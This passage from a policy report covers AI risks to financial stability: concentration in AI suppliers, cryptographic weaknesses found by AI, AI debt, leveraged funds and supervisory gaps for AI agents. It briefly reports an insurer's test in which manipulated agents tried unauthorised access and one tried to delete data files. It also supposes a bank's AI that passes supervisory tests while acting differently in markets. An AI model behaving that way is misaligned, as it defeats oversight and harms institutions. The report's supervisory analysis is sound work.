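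Banks can't easily spread their business across several AI suppliers. OSFI's *FIFAI II*, a report from Canada's banking supervisor on an October 2025 workshop of more than 50 experts, notes that there are few AI suppliers and that switching between them is difficult. Asked to pick up to two measures that would do most to protect the system, 52% of participants chose legislation covering AI suppliers and 27% chose moving AI models to alternative suppliers.

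Britain and the EU already have such laws for technology suppliers in general. In Britain, the Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten financial stability. It named Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle in July 2026. On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock is on the list because other financial firms use its investment software, Aladdin.

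The Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA jointly oversee these companies. National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* explains that the regulators can demand information from a supplier, assess how well it would cope with a failure, and make and enforce rules for it. Their powers cover only the services that matter to the financial system as a whole, and banks remain responsible for managing risks from their own suppliers.

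The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts. European authorities used these registers to help identify the most critical suppliers, and published the first list of 19 companies in November 2025, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). The authorities can inspect these companies, make recommendations, and fine those that withhold information. If a supplier ignores a serious problem, national supervisors can, as a last resort, make banks stop using that supplier. This would be hard to do with a cloud provider that a bank would need years to replace.

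A list can also miss a company whose importance only becomes clear when it fails. On the day the EU published its list, an outage at Cloudflare, an internet company not on the list, disrupted websites around the world. Morgan Lewis' *DORA EU Regulators Announce List of Critical ICT Third-Party Providers* (2025) suggests that authorities could reach such companies indirectly, by examining the subcontractors of those on the list.

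Neither list includes a specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Parliament's Treasury Committee has said that the British government may need to designate specific AI firms as their use in finance grows, according to Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime*. Designation would give regulators information about the developers' backup plans and outages. It would not make banks less dependent on those developers, and neither regime was designed to create competitors to them.

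### Weaknesses in widely used cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Banks use cryptography to keep payment messages secret and to prove who sent them. Much of it relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve, such as finding two large prime numbers from their product. Someone who could solve the problem behind a bank's system might be able to read its messages or forge payment instructions.

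The weaknesses "are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed", according to the joint statement quoted in DT Next's *OpenAI, Anthropic to push forward post-quantum migration to first half of 2027*. A bank therefore has to replace the affected method wherever it uses it, whereas it could fix most of the flaws that Mythos found by correcting a few lines of code.

The companies told the US government before they went public, and they are keeping their methods secret. They see no immediate threat to the public, but America's National Security Agency called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, also saw no immediate threat, but it confirmed that the discovery was new and valid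 and concerned algorithms now in use, The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports.

The findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance that relies on the prime-number problem, according to a Financial Times report cited by the news site Bloomingbit in December 2026. But RSA-2048 is only one of several methods that a typical bank uses. Because the companies have not named the affected algorithms, a bank can't tell which of its systems to change first.

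Replacements already exist. In 2024, the US standards agency NIST published the first "post-quantum" standards, which cryptographers designed to withstand future quantum computers. They use different mathematics, and according to the joint statement, the new findings do not affect them. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had previously planned.

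Banks have been working to a slower timetable. In 2025, Britain's cybersecurity agency advised organisations to move their most important systems to new cryptography by 2031 and the rest by 2035. In July 2026, the Bank of England told firms to begin planning and to stay flexible enough to speed up, while Buch wrote that the move "must start now". These timetables were based on quantum computers being the main danger. If AI can weaken today's cryptography first, 2035 looks too late, at least for systems that carry large payments or connect to the internet.

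But few banks could move as fast as the AI companies. Banks' cryptography is built into cards, cash machines and old payment software, and a payment only goes through if the systems at both ends support the same method. A rushed change could cut a bank off from other banks as effectively as an attack.

Banks should start by making a complete list of where they use each encryption method, which many don't have. They should also give priority to information that must stay secret for decades, because a thief can copy it now and decode it later. AI might one day find weaknesses in the newer methods too, so banks should choose systems that let them change methods again without rebuilding everything. Even a bank that does all this will remain exposed wherever its suppliers still use the old methods.

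## Could a fall in AI investment cause a financial crisis?

A fall in AI investment could cause large losses for investors and perhaps a recession. A financial crisis like the one in 2008 is less likely for now, because shareholders would bear most of the losses and the largest banks have a lot of capital. But the danger is growing, because AI companies have borrowed heavily since 2025 and many hedge funds have used borrowed money to buy the same AI shares.

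### How companies pay for data centres

Until early 2025, the largest technology companies paid for their data centres mostly with profits from advertising, software and other established businesses. If AI had earned less than expected, their shareholders would have made less money, but few lenders would have lost any. By that autumn, the companies were borrowing on a large scale. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle sold a combined $88 billion of bonds, according to Semafor's *Amazon raises $15B in latest Big Tech bond sale* (2025).

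In 2026, most hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest networks of data centres, invested more than their businesses brought in, according to the European Central Bank (ECB) November review cited in Realtid's *ECB varnar för ny kreditrisk*. The gap will probably last, because the ECB expects large American technology companies to invest about $5.5 trillion in total by 2030, according to Europa Press' *El BCE ve "paralelismos" entre el auge del endeudamiento de la IA* (2026).

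The Federal Reserve's report of 13 November counts $680 billion of new debt for data centres and other advanced computing in 2026 up to October, five times the total for 2023. *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) notes that this is nearly a third of all the debt that non-financial companies with good credit ratings have issued this year, up from less than 6% three years ago. Investors now hold more than $1.1 trillion of computing debt through public markets, according to Habertürk's *Fed'in raporu yapay zekanın finansal istikrara yönelik riskler arasında öne çıktığını gösterdi* (2026). Private loans add to this, but nobody knows exactly how much.

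Companies with weaker credit pay more to borrow. They can sell high-yield bonds, which offer more interest because the borrower is more likely to default, or use private credit, which means loans from investment funds rather than banks. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in his November speech in Milan that these companies' borrowing costs had risen so much in recent months that they were increasingly offering lenders their data centres or chips as collateral (quoted in Richter, 2026, *Top 10 Risks of the AI Boom to Financial Stability*).

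Chips are poor collateral for a long loan. If a cloud company borrows $100 million to buy chips and repays $10 million a year, it still owes $50 million after five years. By then, newer chips may have made the old ones almost worthless, and the lender would have little of value to seize if the company defaulted. Realtid reports that the ECB sees this mismatch across the industry, with much of the debt running for longer than the chips will be useful.

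### Debts that do not appear on the balance sheet

A technology company can also get a data centre without borrowing money itself. For a $10 billion data centre, it might sign a 15-year lease with a developer, who would set up a separate company to own the site. That company would borrow the $10 billion from banks, bond investors or a private credit fund, and the lenders would agree because one of the world's richest companies had promised to pay the rent. Under American accounting rules, the lease goes on the technology company's balance sheet only when the data centre is ready to use, as Protos' *ECB finds $4.5 trillion in hidden AI debt* explains. Until then, investors can find it only in the footnotes to the company's accounts.

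The technology company may also guarantee what the chips will be worth. If it promises the lenders that they can sell the chips for $2 billion after four years, and the chips sell for only $500 million, it has to pay the other $1.5 billion. Chip prices would fall that far only if better chips had arrived or demand for AI had slumped. In a slump, the company would also be losing income from its own data centres.

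The Federal Reserve estimates that Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle have more than $3 trillion of such commitments. More than $2 trillion is guarantees and contracts, and about $1 trillion is leases that have not yet started. By comparison, Barr expects the seven largest AI companies' balance-sheet debt to pass $800 billion by the end of the year. The ECB's estimate of the commitments, published five days after the Federal Reserve's, is $4.5 trillion. Protos notes that the ECB also counted Anthropic, which probably explains part of the difference.

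Neither total is comparable to ordinary debt. Both include payments due over many years, which the Federal Reserve adds up at face value, even though $100 due in ten years is worth only about $61 today at 5% interest. The companies will also receive electricity, buildings and computing in return. And the totals may count some computing twice, once when Anthropic promises to rent it from a cloud company and again when the cloud company promises to lease the building. Still, a company can't easily cancel a 15-year lease when its customers leave, so the commitments would hurt in a downturn much as debt would.

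### When suppliers fund their customers

In circular financing, a supplier gives a customer the money to buy its products. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI start-up and the start-up spends it all on the chipmaker's chips, the chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales. If the chips cost $3 billion to make, it also reports a gross profit of $7 billion, even though nobody who uses AI has paid anything yet.

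It can make sense for a chipmaker to invest in start-ups that buy its chips. Carmakers lend to people who buy their cars, and a chipmaker may know better than a bank which start-ups will succeed. But the start-up must eventually earn enough from its own customers to replace the chipmaker's money. If it can't, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a large customer. This happened to Lucent, an American telecoms equipment maker, which lent to its customers in the late 1990s and lost billions when many of them failed.

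Cloud companies and chipmakers have invested more than $100 billion in AI developers and smaller cloud companies, according to Barr. He said this was a small part of the investors' balance sheets but critical for the companies that received it. When an AI developer's valuation rises, a cloud company that owns part of it can report the gain as profit. Europa Press writes that such gains account for a growing part of the largest cloud companies' profit growth. If AI valuations fell, these companies would report losses on their stakes instead, even if their cloud business had not changed.

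Schroeder reports that, in the Federal Reserve's view, these arrangements could let large companies absorb losses that would otherwise fall on banks and bondholders, but the companies' own exposure to a downturn could be much larger than their balance sheets suggest. If the seven companies stay as profitable as they are now, the protection for banks and bondholders will probably outweigh this risk. That protection would be weaker in a long slump, when many guarantees would fall due together.

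### Why borrowed money forces funds to sell

Much of the danger comes from investors who borrow to buy AI shares. A fund with $100 of its own money that borrows another $300 can hold $400 of shares, so its leverage is four-to-one. If the shares fall by 15%, they are worth $340. The fund still owes $300, so only $40 of its own money is left. At four-to-one, $40 supports $160 of shares, and the fund has to sell $180, more than half of what it holds. In general:

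forced sale = original holdings × fall in price × (leverage − 1)

In this example, the forced sale is $400 × 0.15 × 3 = $180. An investor who has not borrowed has leverage of 1, so their forced sale is zero. They may still choose to sell, but no lender can demand it.

The first sale can lead to others. If it lowers the price by another 5%, the remaining $160 of shares are worth $152, the fund's own money falls to $32, and it must sell another $24 of shares. Lenders often make things worse by allowing less leverage when prices swing. If they had cut the limit to two-to-one after the first fall, the fund would have had to sell $260 of its $340 of shares. If the price had dropped by more than 25% before the fund could sell, the fund would have lost all its own money and the lenders would have taken the rest of the loss.

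### The near-collapse of Situational Awareness

This happened to a large AI investor in July 2026. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had founded the hedge fund Situational Awareness about two years earlier, with no experience as a professional investor. He expected demand for AI to keep growing and bought shares in companies that would supply it, including the memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Sandisk, the cloud companies CoreWeave and Nebius, and the fuel-cell maker Bloom Energy. The fund also had stakes in private companies, including one in Anthropic worth about $5 billion, according to Schick's *Hedgefonds von deutschem KI-Wunderkind*.

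The fund borrowed from banks to buy more shares, and at its peak it was up more than 400% for the year. Its trouble started in South Korea, where SK Hynix and Samsung make up half of the main share index. Morrow and Towfighi report in *The market’s big AI doubts are exposing the riskiest players* that the index peaked on 22 June and then fell by 28%. In July, an index of American-listed chip shares fell by more than 20%. The fund's banks demanded more collateral. The fund's stake in Anthropic was little help, because a private company's shares can take weeks to sell.

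Ken Griffin, the founder of the much larger investment firm Citadel, heard about the problem and phoned Aschenbrenner. Schick writes that they negotiated through the night and agreed on a sale shortly before American markets opened on Thursday 30 July. Citadel bought most of the fund's listed shares at a discount.

Reports differ on how much the fund sold. Morrow and Towfighi write in one place that it sold most of its listed shares and in another that it sold all of them. Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy (2026) report in *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* that Citadel bought only the part of the portfolio that the fund had financed with borrowed money, and that the fund kept the rest. Selling that part would have been enough to end the margin calls.

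Zuckerman and colleagues put the fund's size at "well over $20 billion", while Bloomberg (2026) says $45 billion. These figures don't contradict each other, and the lower one may be older. Schick, who draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says the fund lost 67% in July and shrank from $45 billion to about $10 billion, but a 67% loss would leave about $15 billion. The $10 billion may leave out the Anthropic stake, whose estimated value equals the $5 billion difference, or investors may have withdrawn some money.

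The reported returns are consistent with each other. A fund that gains 445% and then loses 67% is still up 80%, which is Schick's figure for the year after the crash. We can also roughly estimate the fund's leverage from the loss. If the shares it held had fallen by 25% on average, a 67% loss would mean that it held about $2.70 of shares for each dollar of its own. Its leverage would have been lower if the shares had fallen further, or if much of the loss came from the discount to Citadel.

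Semafor's *High-flying hedge fund sells holdings to Citadel after AI losses* compares Situational Awareness's sale to the collapse of the investment firm Archegos in 2021. Both firms had borrowed to make large bets on a few shares. But Archegos' banks raced to sell its shares, whereas Citadel took over most of Situational Awareness's in one night. When the news came out, shares in companies the fund had owned rose, and the wider American market was within 3% of its record high.

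The rescue worked because Citadel had money to spare and saw a bargain. If ten similar funds had needed a buyer on the same night, some would probably have had to sell on the open market. The fund survived, and Bloomberg reports that it is making new investments. South Korea's government reacted to the turmoil by restricting funds that let small investors make leveraged bets on a single company's shares.

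### The October and November sell-off

AI shares fell again in the autumn. The Nasdaq, a share index with many technology companies, peaked on 6 October. It fell two days later on news that OpenAI's revenue was running about $20 billion a year below what some investors had expected, according to Hindustan Times' *The Month That Rocked the AI Trade and Rewired Wall Street*.

AI companies sold $13 billion of high-yield bonds in September, but then investors almost stopped buying them. By 15 October, one of CoreWeave's bonds yielded over 10 percentage points more than comparable US government bonds, a level traders call "distressed". CoreWeave did not have to pay that rate on its existing debt, but new borrowing would have become much more expensive. The Nasdaq 100, an index of the largest companies on the exchange, fell 6.7% in October.

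The worst day was 5 November, two days after midterm elections that made delays to data centres more likely. Nasdaq shares lost about $2.5 trillion, and the main chip index fell by 12%, its largest drop since March 2020. A fund with $400 of chip shares and leverage of four-to-one would have lost nearly half of its own money that day and had to sell $144 of shares to return to that leverage. A week later, Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, and the company lost $573 billion of its value in a week, more than any company had lost before. His resignation was little evidence about the demand for AI, so losses on this scale can start with events that have almost nothing to do with whether AI is profitable.

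Hedge funds were vulnerable because so many had made the same bet on AI. AI positions produced almost 85% of the extra returns that stock-picking funds earned in the first half of the year, according to Goldman Sachs, whose researchers called the boom "One Big Trade". A separate Hindustan Times article reports that 47% of hedge funds' holdings depended on AI in June. Using the same AI model can also lead funds into the same trades, but these funds made them because investing in AI was popular.

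Some of the largest funds, known as multi-strategy funds, divide their money among many teams that trade independently, so that one team's gains can offset another's losses. This should have made them safer, but a team's bet on copper does little to offset another team's losses on AI shares if the price of copper depends on how many data centres companies build. Many of these funds also make a team start selling once it has lost 5%, and may close it after a loss of 7.5%. This rule protects a fund from a bad trader, but when teams at many funds own the same shares, it makes them sell at the same time.

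Hedge funds probably did not lead the crash on 5 November. UBS data show that they had sold more on six other days in the previous month than they did that day, and by then they had little left to sell. On 9 November, AI accounted for only 32% of their holdings. Crowding seems to have done most of its damage in October, when many hedge funds had their worst month since the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. The November crash shows that AI shares can fall sharply even after many leveraged funds have reduced their bets.

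Borrowing less made these losses easier to survive. Value Aligned Research Advisors, a hedge fund with a portfolio similar to Situational Awareness's, lost 44% in July and 33% in October, Bloomberg reports. It told investors in November that it had always held more collateral than its lenders required and was keeping its leverage near the low end of its usual range. One class of its shares was still up 13% for the year at the end of October.

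### Would the losses spread beyond investors?

Two earlier crashes suggest what to look for. When the dot-com boom ended, the Nasdaq fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and shareholders lost trillions of dollars. Yet the American recession of 2001 was short and mild, and few banks failed. The market for subprime mortgages, which are home loans to people with weak credit, was worth about $1.5 trillion in 2006, or 10.9% of American GDP, according to Ara. Losses on these loans helped cause the worst financial crisis since the 1930s.

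The main difference was who took the losses. A pension fund that owns shares outright can lose half their value without having to sell any. In 2008, many of the losses fell on banks and funds that had borrowed to buy mortgage debt and had to renew some of those loans every day. Lehman Brothers, the American investment bank that failed that September, had about $30 of assets for each dollar of its own money, so a fall of little more than 3% in the value of its assets was enough to wipe that money out. Lenders couldn't tell which other banks had similar losses, so they stopped lending to many of them.

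AI debt looks more like the dot-com case so far. Pension funds, insurers and bond funds buy many of the large technology companies' bonds. These investors mostly don't borrow much, and the companies are unlikely to default soon. The riskier debt of data-centre developers may end up with high-yield bond funds, insurers and private credit funds, according to UA.News' *Fed finds over $3T in off-balance-sheet AI obligations*. High-yield bond funds are vulnerable to runs.

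Private credit funds are less exposed to runs because many of their investors have agreed to leave their money in for years. In May, the ECB noted that private credit, unlike subprime lending, uses little borrowed money and relies mostly on long-term funding, Ara reports. The ECB also simulated a severe shock to private credit and found that direct losses for eurozone financial firms would be limited, according to the Financial Times article *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*. The ECB warned that this could change if lending to AI companies kept growing fast.

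Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026) reports that the largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data-centre developers, their financing vehicles and utilities. Much of this exposure is to companies that would survive a bust. If borrowers defaulted on a tenth of it and the banks recovered half, the banks would lose about $50 billion, which is less than the $58 billion profit JPMorgan made in 2024. Euro-area banks are also "well positioned" to absorb shocks, according to the ECB review quoted in The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026), but some other financial firms have weaker safeguards.

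Barr told the Milan conference that he was "less concerned about direct losses", because the boom still relies on a limited amount of debt. He worried more that a sharp fall could force hedge funds to sell, setting off fire sales. The largest banks lend to these funds, so a bank with few AI loans could still lose money if a fund failed. Events in 2026 support this ranking of the dangers. Leveraged funds lost heavily in July and October, and no banking crisis followed. But both episodes were small compared with a 78% fall, and in July a rich buyer was available.

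A bust could also hurt banks through the wider economy. The ECB estimates that AI needs annual investment worth more than 3% of American GDP, Europa Press reports. Halving that investment would cut the country's output by up to 1.5%, though less in practice because many of the chips are imported. If households also lost $10 trillion on their shares and cut their annual spending by three cents for each dollar lost, a typical estimate, they would spend $300 billion less a year, or about 1% of GDP. This would probably cause a recession, and banks would lose money on ordinary loans to shops and homeowners.

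The risk will grow if borrowing continues at this pace. At the 2026 rate, outstanding computing debt on public markets would double in about 16 months if companies repaid none of it. iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk* reports a warning from the rating agency Moody's that some weaker borrowers may struggle to replace loans that fall due between 2027 and 2029. Even a company with a busy data centre can be unable to renew a loan if lenders have become nervous about AI in general. *OCC Flags Credit Risks For Banks In AI Infrastructure Boom* (Hill, 2026) reports that American bank supervisors warned in November about opaque funding, chips that lose value quickly and local opposition to data centres.

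Concern about AI has spread quickly among people who watch the financial system. In March, the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) noted significant increases in exposure to AI investment across the financial system. In the Federal Reserve's autumn survey, 87% of respondents named AI as a risk, up from 50% in the spring. But the survey had only 23 respondents, and their worries about AI included cyberattacks. Those worries are also weak evidence of how likely a crisis is. Barr himself said there may be no bust, and that customers may use all the computing that companies are now building, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Warns AI Investment Reversal Could Trigger ‘Self-Reinforcing Fire Sales’*.

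An AI bust would be more dangerous if it came during trouble in government bond markets. TechCentral.ie's *ECB fears AI bubble and draws comparison with dotcom crash* reports that the ECB warned in the same review that government borrowing costs had reached levels not seen in decades. Investors usually buy government bonds when shares fall, which raises bond prices and cushions their losses. If shares and bonds fell together, leveraged funds would have fewer safe assets to sell, and it would cost governments more to help.

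### What a bust would do to AI risk

A bust would probably slow the development of more capable AI, because developers need a lot of computing to train and run their models. Suppose a developer quadruples the computing it uses for training every year, and a bust reduces this to doubling. A 16-fold increase would then take four years instead of two. Safety researchers and lawmakers would have two more years to prepare for whatever that computing made possible.

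A crash might delay AI progress less than the fall in share prices suggests. If the owners of data centres went bankrupt, lenders would take over the buildings and rent out the chips, perhaps at a fraction of today's price. University researchers could then afford experiments that only large companies can run now, but so could developers that take fewer precautions. Better training methods would also continue to make each chip more useful, though developers with less money could run fewer experiments to find them.

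Financial pressure could make the surviving developers less careful. A company that must repay a loan in six months has a strong reason to release its next model early, and it may see safety testing as an easy expense to cut. Some developers would probably fail or sell themselves to a cloud company. With fewer rivals, the survivors might feel less need to rush, but a fault in one of their models would affect more customers.

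A bust would also reduce donations for AI safety research. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, is one of the field's largest funders, and much of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune came largely from Meta shares. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, most of which is presumably in the company's newly listed shares. A foundation that has $10 billion, 60% of it in AI-related shares, and gives away 5% a year can donate $500 million. If those shares halve in value, it can donate only $350 million.

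AI safety researchers have lost a major donor before. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX's charitable Future Fund had committed about $160 million to AI safety and other causes, but it stopped paying grants when FTX collapsed in November 2022. Some organisations had already hired people because they expected grants that never arrived, and others later had to return the money they had received.

Donors still have a reason to keep their AI shares, a strategy some philanthropists call mission hedging. If AI advances quickly, the shares will probably rise, and donors will have more to spend when safety work is most urgent. If AI stalls, they will have less, but the work can wait. This works only as long as share prices follow the technology. In 2026, AI shares also fell because of interest rates, an election and a chief executive's resignation, none of which made AI models less capable. A crash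 of that kind could cut safety budgets while the models kept improving. Donors could protect researchers by selling some AI shares while prices are still high and keeping two or three years' worth of grants in short-term government bonds.

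## Are financial authorities equipped to supervise AI in finance?

Financial authorities are fairly well equipped to supervise the AI that banks have used for years, such as models that score loan applicants. They are much less ready for failures that many firms share and for AI agents, whose behaviour can change after a bank has tested them. Much of their new guidance on these risks is voluntary.

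### How supervisors check a model

Suppose a bank wants a model that predicts which borrowers will default. Its developers take the records of 100,000 past loans, build the model on 70,000 of them and test it on the other 30,000. If the model gives a group of borrowers a 2% chance of default, about 2% of that group should have defaulted. The developers write down what data they used, what they assumed and where the model might fail. A separate team then looks for faults, and the bank keeps comparing predictions with results for as long as it uses the model.

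The supervisor usually doesn't repeat these tests. It reads the documents, questions the staff and checks whether the second team had the skill and authority to reject the model. This approach suits credit-scoring models, because the same application gets the same score until the bank changes the model, and defaults show within a few years whether the scores were right.

An agent is harder to test. If it chooses among five options at each of ten steps, it can take almost ten million different paths, so testers can only try a sample. A language model may also choose differently when it faces the same situation again. If 1,000 test runs produce no serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an agent that does 10,000 tasks a day would make about 30 serious errors daily.

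Even that estimate holds only while the agent and its work stay the same. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) warns that agents can change when they gain new tools or receive new prompts (quoted in PYMNTS, *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation*, 2026). *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) argues that one-time validation and periodic reviews therefore cannot work for agents, which need constant monitoring. A bank can also set limits outside the agent, such as a cap on payments in its payment software, so that they still work if the agent's behaviour changes.

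The bank may not know enough about the agent to write a proper file on it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that the developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how a bank will use the model, and that the bank may not know those weaknesses. They would keep the bank primarily responsible but give some responsibility to developers and to the companies that adapt their models.

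### Failures that no single firm can see

Suppose ten banks use agents that each sell £1 billion of government bonds when markets come under stress. The market can absorb £4 billion a day, so each agent looks prudent on its own and passes its tests, but together they try to sell £10 billion. A supervisor could review all ten banks' files without finding a mistake, because the danger is visible only in the combined sales.

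The Bank of England did something like this in an exercise that ended in 2024. It put about 50 banks, funds and other firms through the same imaginary market shock and let them revise their plans as conditions changed. Some funds had counted on borrowing that the banks would not provide. The exercise took about 17 months, which is far too slow for testing AI agents that might change every few weeks.

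Supervisors would also need to know which firms' products run on the same AI model, but few collect this information systematically. In October 2025, the FSB found that many authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI-related weaknesses, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB publishes report on monitoring AI adoption and related vulnerabilities* (2025).

### What the American guidance leaves out

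American bank regulators first set out their full approach to checking models in 2011. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which excludes generative and agentic AI. Bowman confirmed the exclusion in the speech the Fed published on 1 May, saying that supervisors had stretched the old guidance beyond its original purpose and that new technologies may need a different approach.

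Under the guidance quoted in American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, banks should use their general risk management and governance to decide what controls the excluded systems need. The guidance still covers other AI, such as machine-learning credit scores. A bank may therefore have more detailed guidance for a model that ranks loan applicants than for an agent that can move money.

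The guidance is weak even for the models it covers, so the exclusion matters less. *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026), from the OCC, which supervises national banks, says that the guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets and that supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. Supervisors can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law.

Bowman is right that the old tests fit agents badly, and a hasty replacement could have locked in the wrong tests. But banks are deploying agents now. The agencies promised to ask "in the near future" for views on how banks should manage AI models, according to Davis Polk's *Visual memo key changes under federal banking agencies' revised model risk*, but such a request is only an early step towards new guidance.

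### The Financial Stability Board's 12 practices

Bowman also chairs the FSB committee that led work on 12 "sound practices" for AI, which the FSB published in final form on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) lists them. Four concern the whole firm, whose leaders should set a direction for AI, make clear who is responsible for it, include it in the firm's risk management, and update all of this as the technology changes.

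The other eight apply to each use of AI. Firms should assess its risks, choose suitable technology, keep their data accurate and secure, and understand how the system reaches its results. They should also monitor its performance, keep it under human supervision, protect it from cyberattacks and manage their dependence on suppliers.

The practices are not binding. The FSB's June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), called them a "menu" for all types of financial firms, from which small firms could take only what was relevant. National authorities could turn some of them into rules, but the industry opposes this. The GFMA, a lobby group for large financial firms, urged the FSB to keep to broad principles (GFMA, 2026).

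The FSB's final version is stricter about agents than the draft. The FSB now wants firms to define when an agent must ask a person for approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. It also dropped its advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", because agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. In one of the final version's case studies, a large life insurer found in testing that people could manipulate its agents into trying to access systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files.

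Human approval works only if few actions need it. If an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one, checking a day's actions takes 333 hours. If only the riskiest 1% need approval, it takes a little over three hours. The rule that selects this 1% is then the most important safeguard, because nobody checks the other actions in advance.

A larger gap is that none of the practices deals directly with markets that move together, one of four ways the FSB says AI could threaten financial stability. The practices do address the other three, which are reliance on a few suppliers, cyberattacks, and poor models or data. A firm could follow all 12 practices and still sell at the same moment as everyone else, because it cannot see what its rivals' systems will do. Only an authority that collects data from many firms could spot this risk, and the practices are written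 for firms.

### Britain's "wait and see" approach

The British Parliament's Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of lawmakers, was harsher in its report of 20 January 2026. It concluded that regulators were doing too little to stop AI from harming consumers or destabilising markets, and criticised their "wait and see" approach. The committee had received 84 written submissions and letters from six large AI and cloud companies, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026).

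A committee of British lawmakers asked the Bank of England and the FCA to run AI stress tests (Reuters, *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say*, 2026). An ordinary stress test measures whether a bank could survive a recession, while an AI stress test might examine what 30 banks would do if the model they all use to manage cash started to misread the market. The committee also gave the FCA until the end of 2026 to explain in detail what consumer protection rules require of firms that use AI.

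On 16 April, the committee published replies from the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA. The Treasury agreed that safe adoption of AI offers significant opportunities for consumers and the economy, and acknowledged the risks, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). In July the Treasury named the first four critical suppliers, as the committee had urged, but regulators can't learn from this how banks' AI systems would behave together in a crisis. The stress tests would address that question more directly.

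### Do supervisors need their own AI?

Danielsson and Uthemann argue in an article for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) that authorities risk losing control unless they use AI themselves. Private-sector AI can find gaps in the rules faster than officials can close them. In a crisis, it could move money within minutes, before officials had arranged a meeting.

Danielsson and Uthemann propose a direct link between the supervisor's AI and each bank's. The supervisor's system could describe a 5% fall in bond prices to every bank's AI, collect the planned trades and add them up. In the example of the ten banks, it would find the £10 billion of sales before any bank sold. A supervisor could run every night the kind of exercise that took the Bank of England 17 months. They also want emergency lending that starts automatically, and think crises become more likely if private AI concludes that the authorities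 are unprepared.

Danielsson and Uthemann estimate that a high-quality private AI system costs hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions, and they doubt that most authorities could build their own. A supervisor could instead adapt an open-weight model for far less, but it would still have to compete with hedge funds for people with the skills to do this.

Authorities may not need to match private firms' technology. Cecchetti and colleagues note that supervisors never kept up with high-frequency traders, and that this caused no apparent harm to the financial system as a whole. The researchers expect AI to be different because it will spread much more widely. Still, simple, inexpensive limits such as circuit breakers provide some protection.

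Authorities could also share the expense, but the law often stops them from sharing data. Danielsson and Uthemann suggest federated learning, in which each authority trains a copy of a model on its own data and shares only the model's internal numbers, called weights. They overstate the protection this gives when they say there is practically no way to recover the original data from the weights. In 2019, researchers at MIT reconstructed training images from the updates that participants exchange in some forms of federated learning. Authorities can add random noise to protect the data, but this makes the model less accurate.

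A supervisor's AI could also make the same mistakes as the systems it monitors. Suppose a bank's AI and the supervisor's AI each miss 10% of dangerous situations. If their errors are unrelated, only 1% of dangerous situations get past both, but if they run on the same foundation model, they may miss the same 10%, and the second check adds nothing. Kurshan and colleagues recommend a variety of monitoring systems, some run by regulators and others by independent auditors. One system shared by 20 authorities would be cheaper, but all 20 would then miss the same problems.

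Banks could also learn to game the supervisor's model. If a bank's AI can see how the supervisor's system reacts, it can try 10,000 versions of a risky portfolio until one passes. It might also give safe answers in tests and act differently in the market. For years, Volkswagen similarly sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A supervisor could keep its scoring secret, vary its questions and compare the AI's answers with the bank's real trades. These measures would not fully solve the problem, because crises are rare and there may be no trades from an earlier one to compare.

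The case for supervisors using AI themselves is therefore strongest for gathering information and rehearsing crises, where a person can question the result before acting on it. It is weaker for AI that intervenes in markets by itself, because a mistake could start the panic the intervention was meant to stop, whereas a mistake in a rehearsal only wastes staff time.

### The European policy options

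Cecchetti and colleagues list a wider range of options in their report for the European Systemic Risk Board. The report is expert advice and does not commit the EU to anything. Authorities already have some of the powers it describes, but the options that need new rules are still largely proposals.

| Option | What exists so far |
|---|---|
| More capital for banks that use AI carelessly | Supervisors can already demand this from individual banks |
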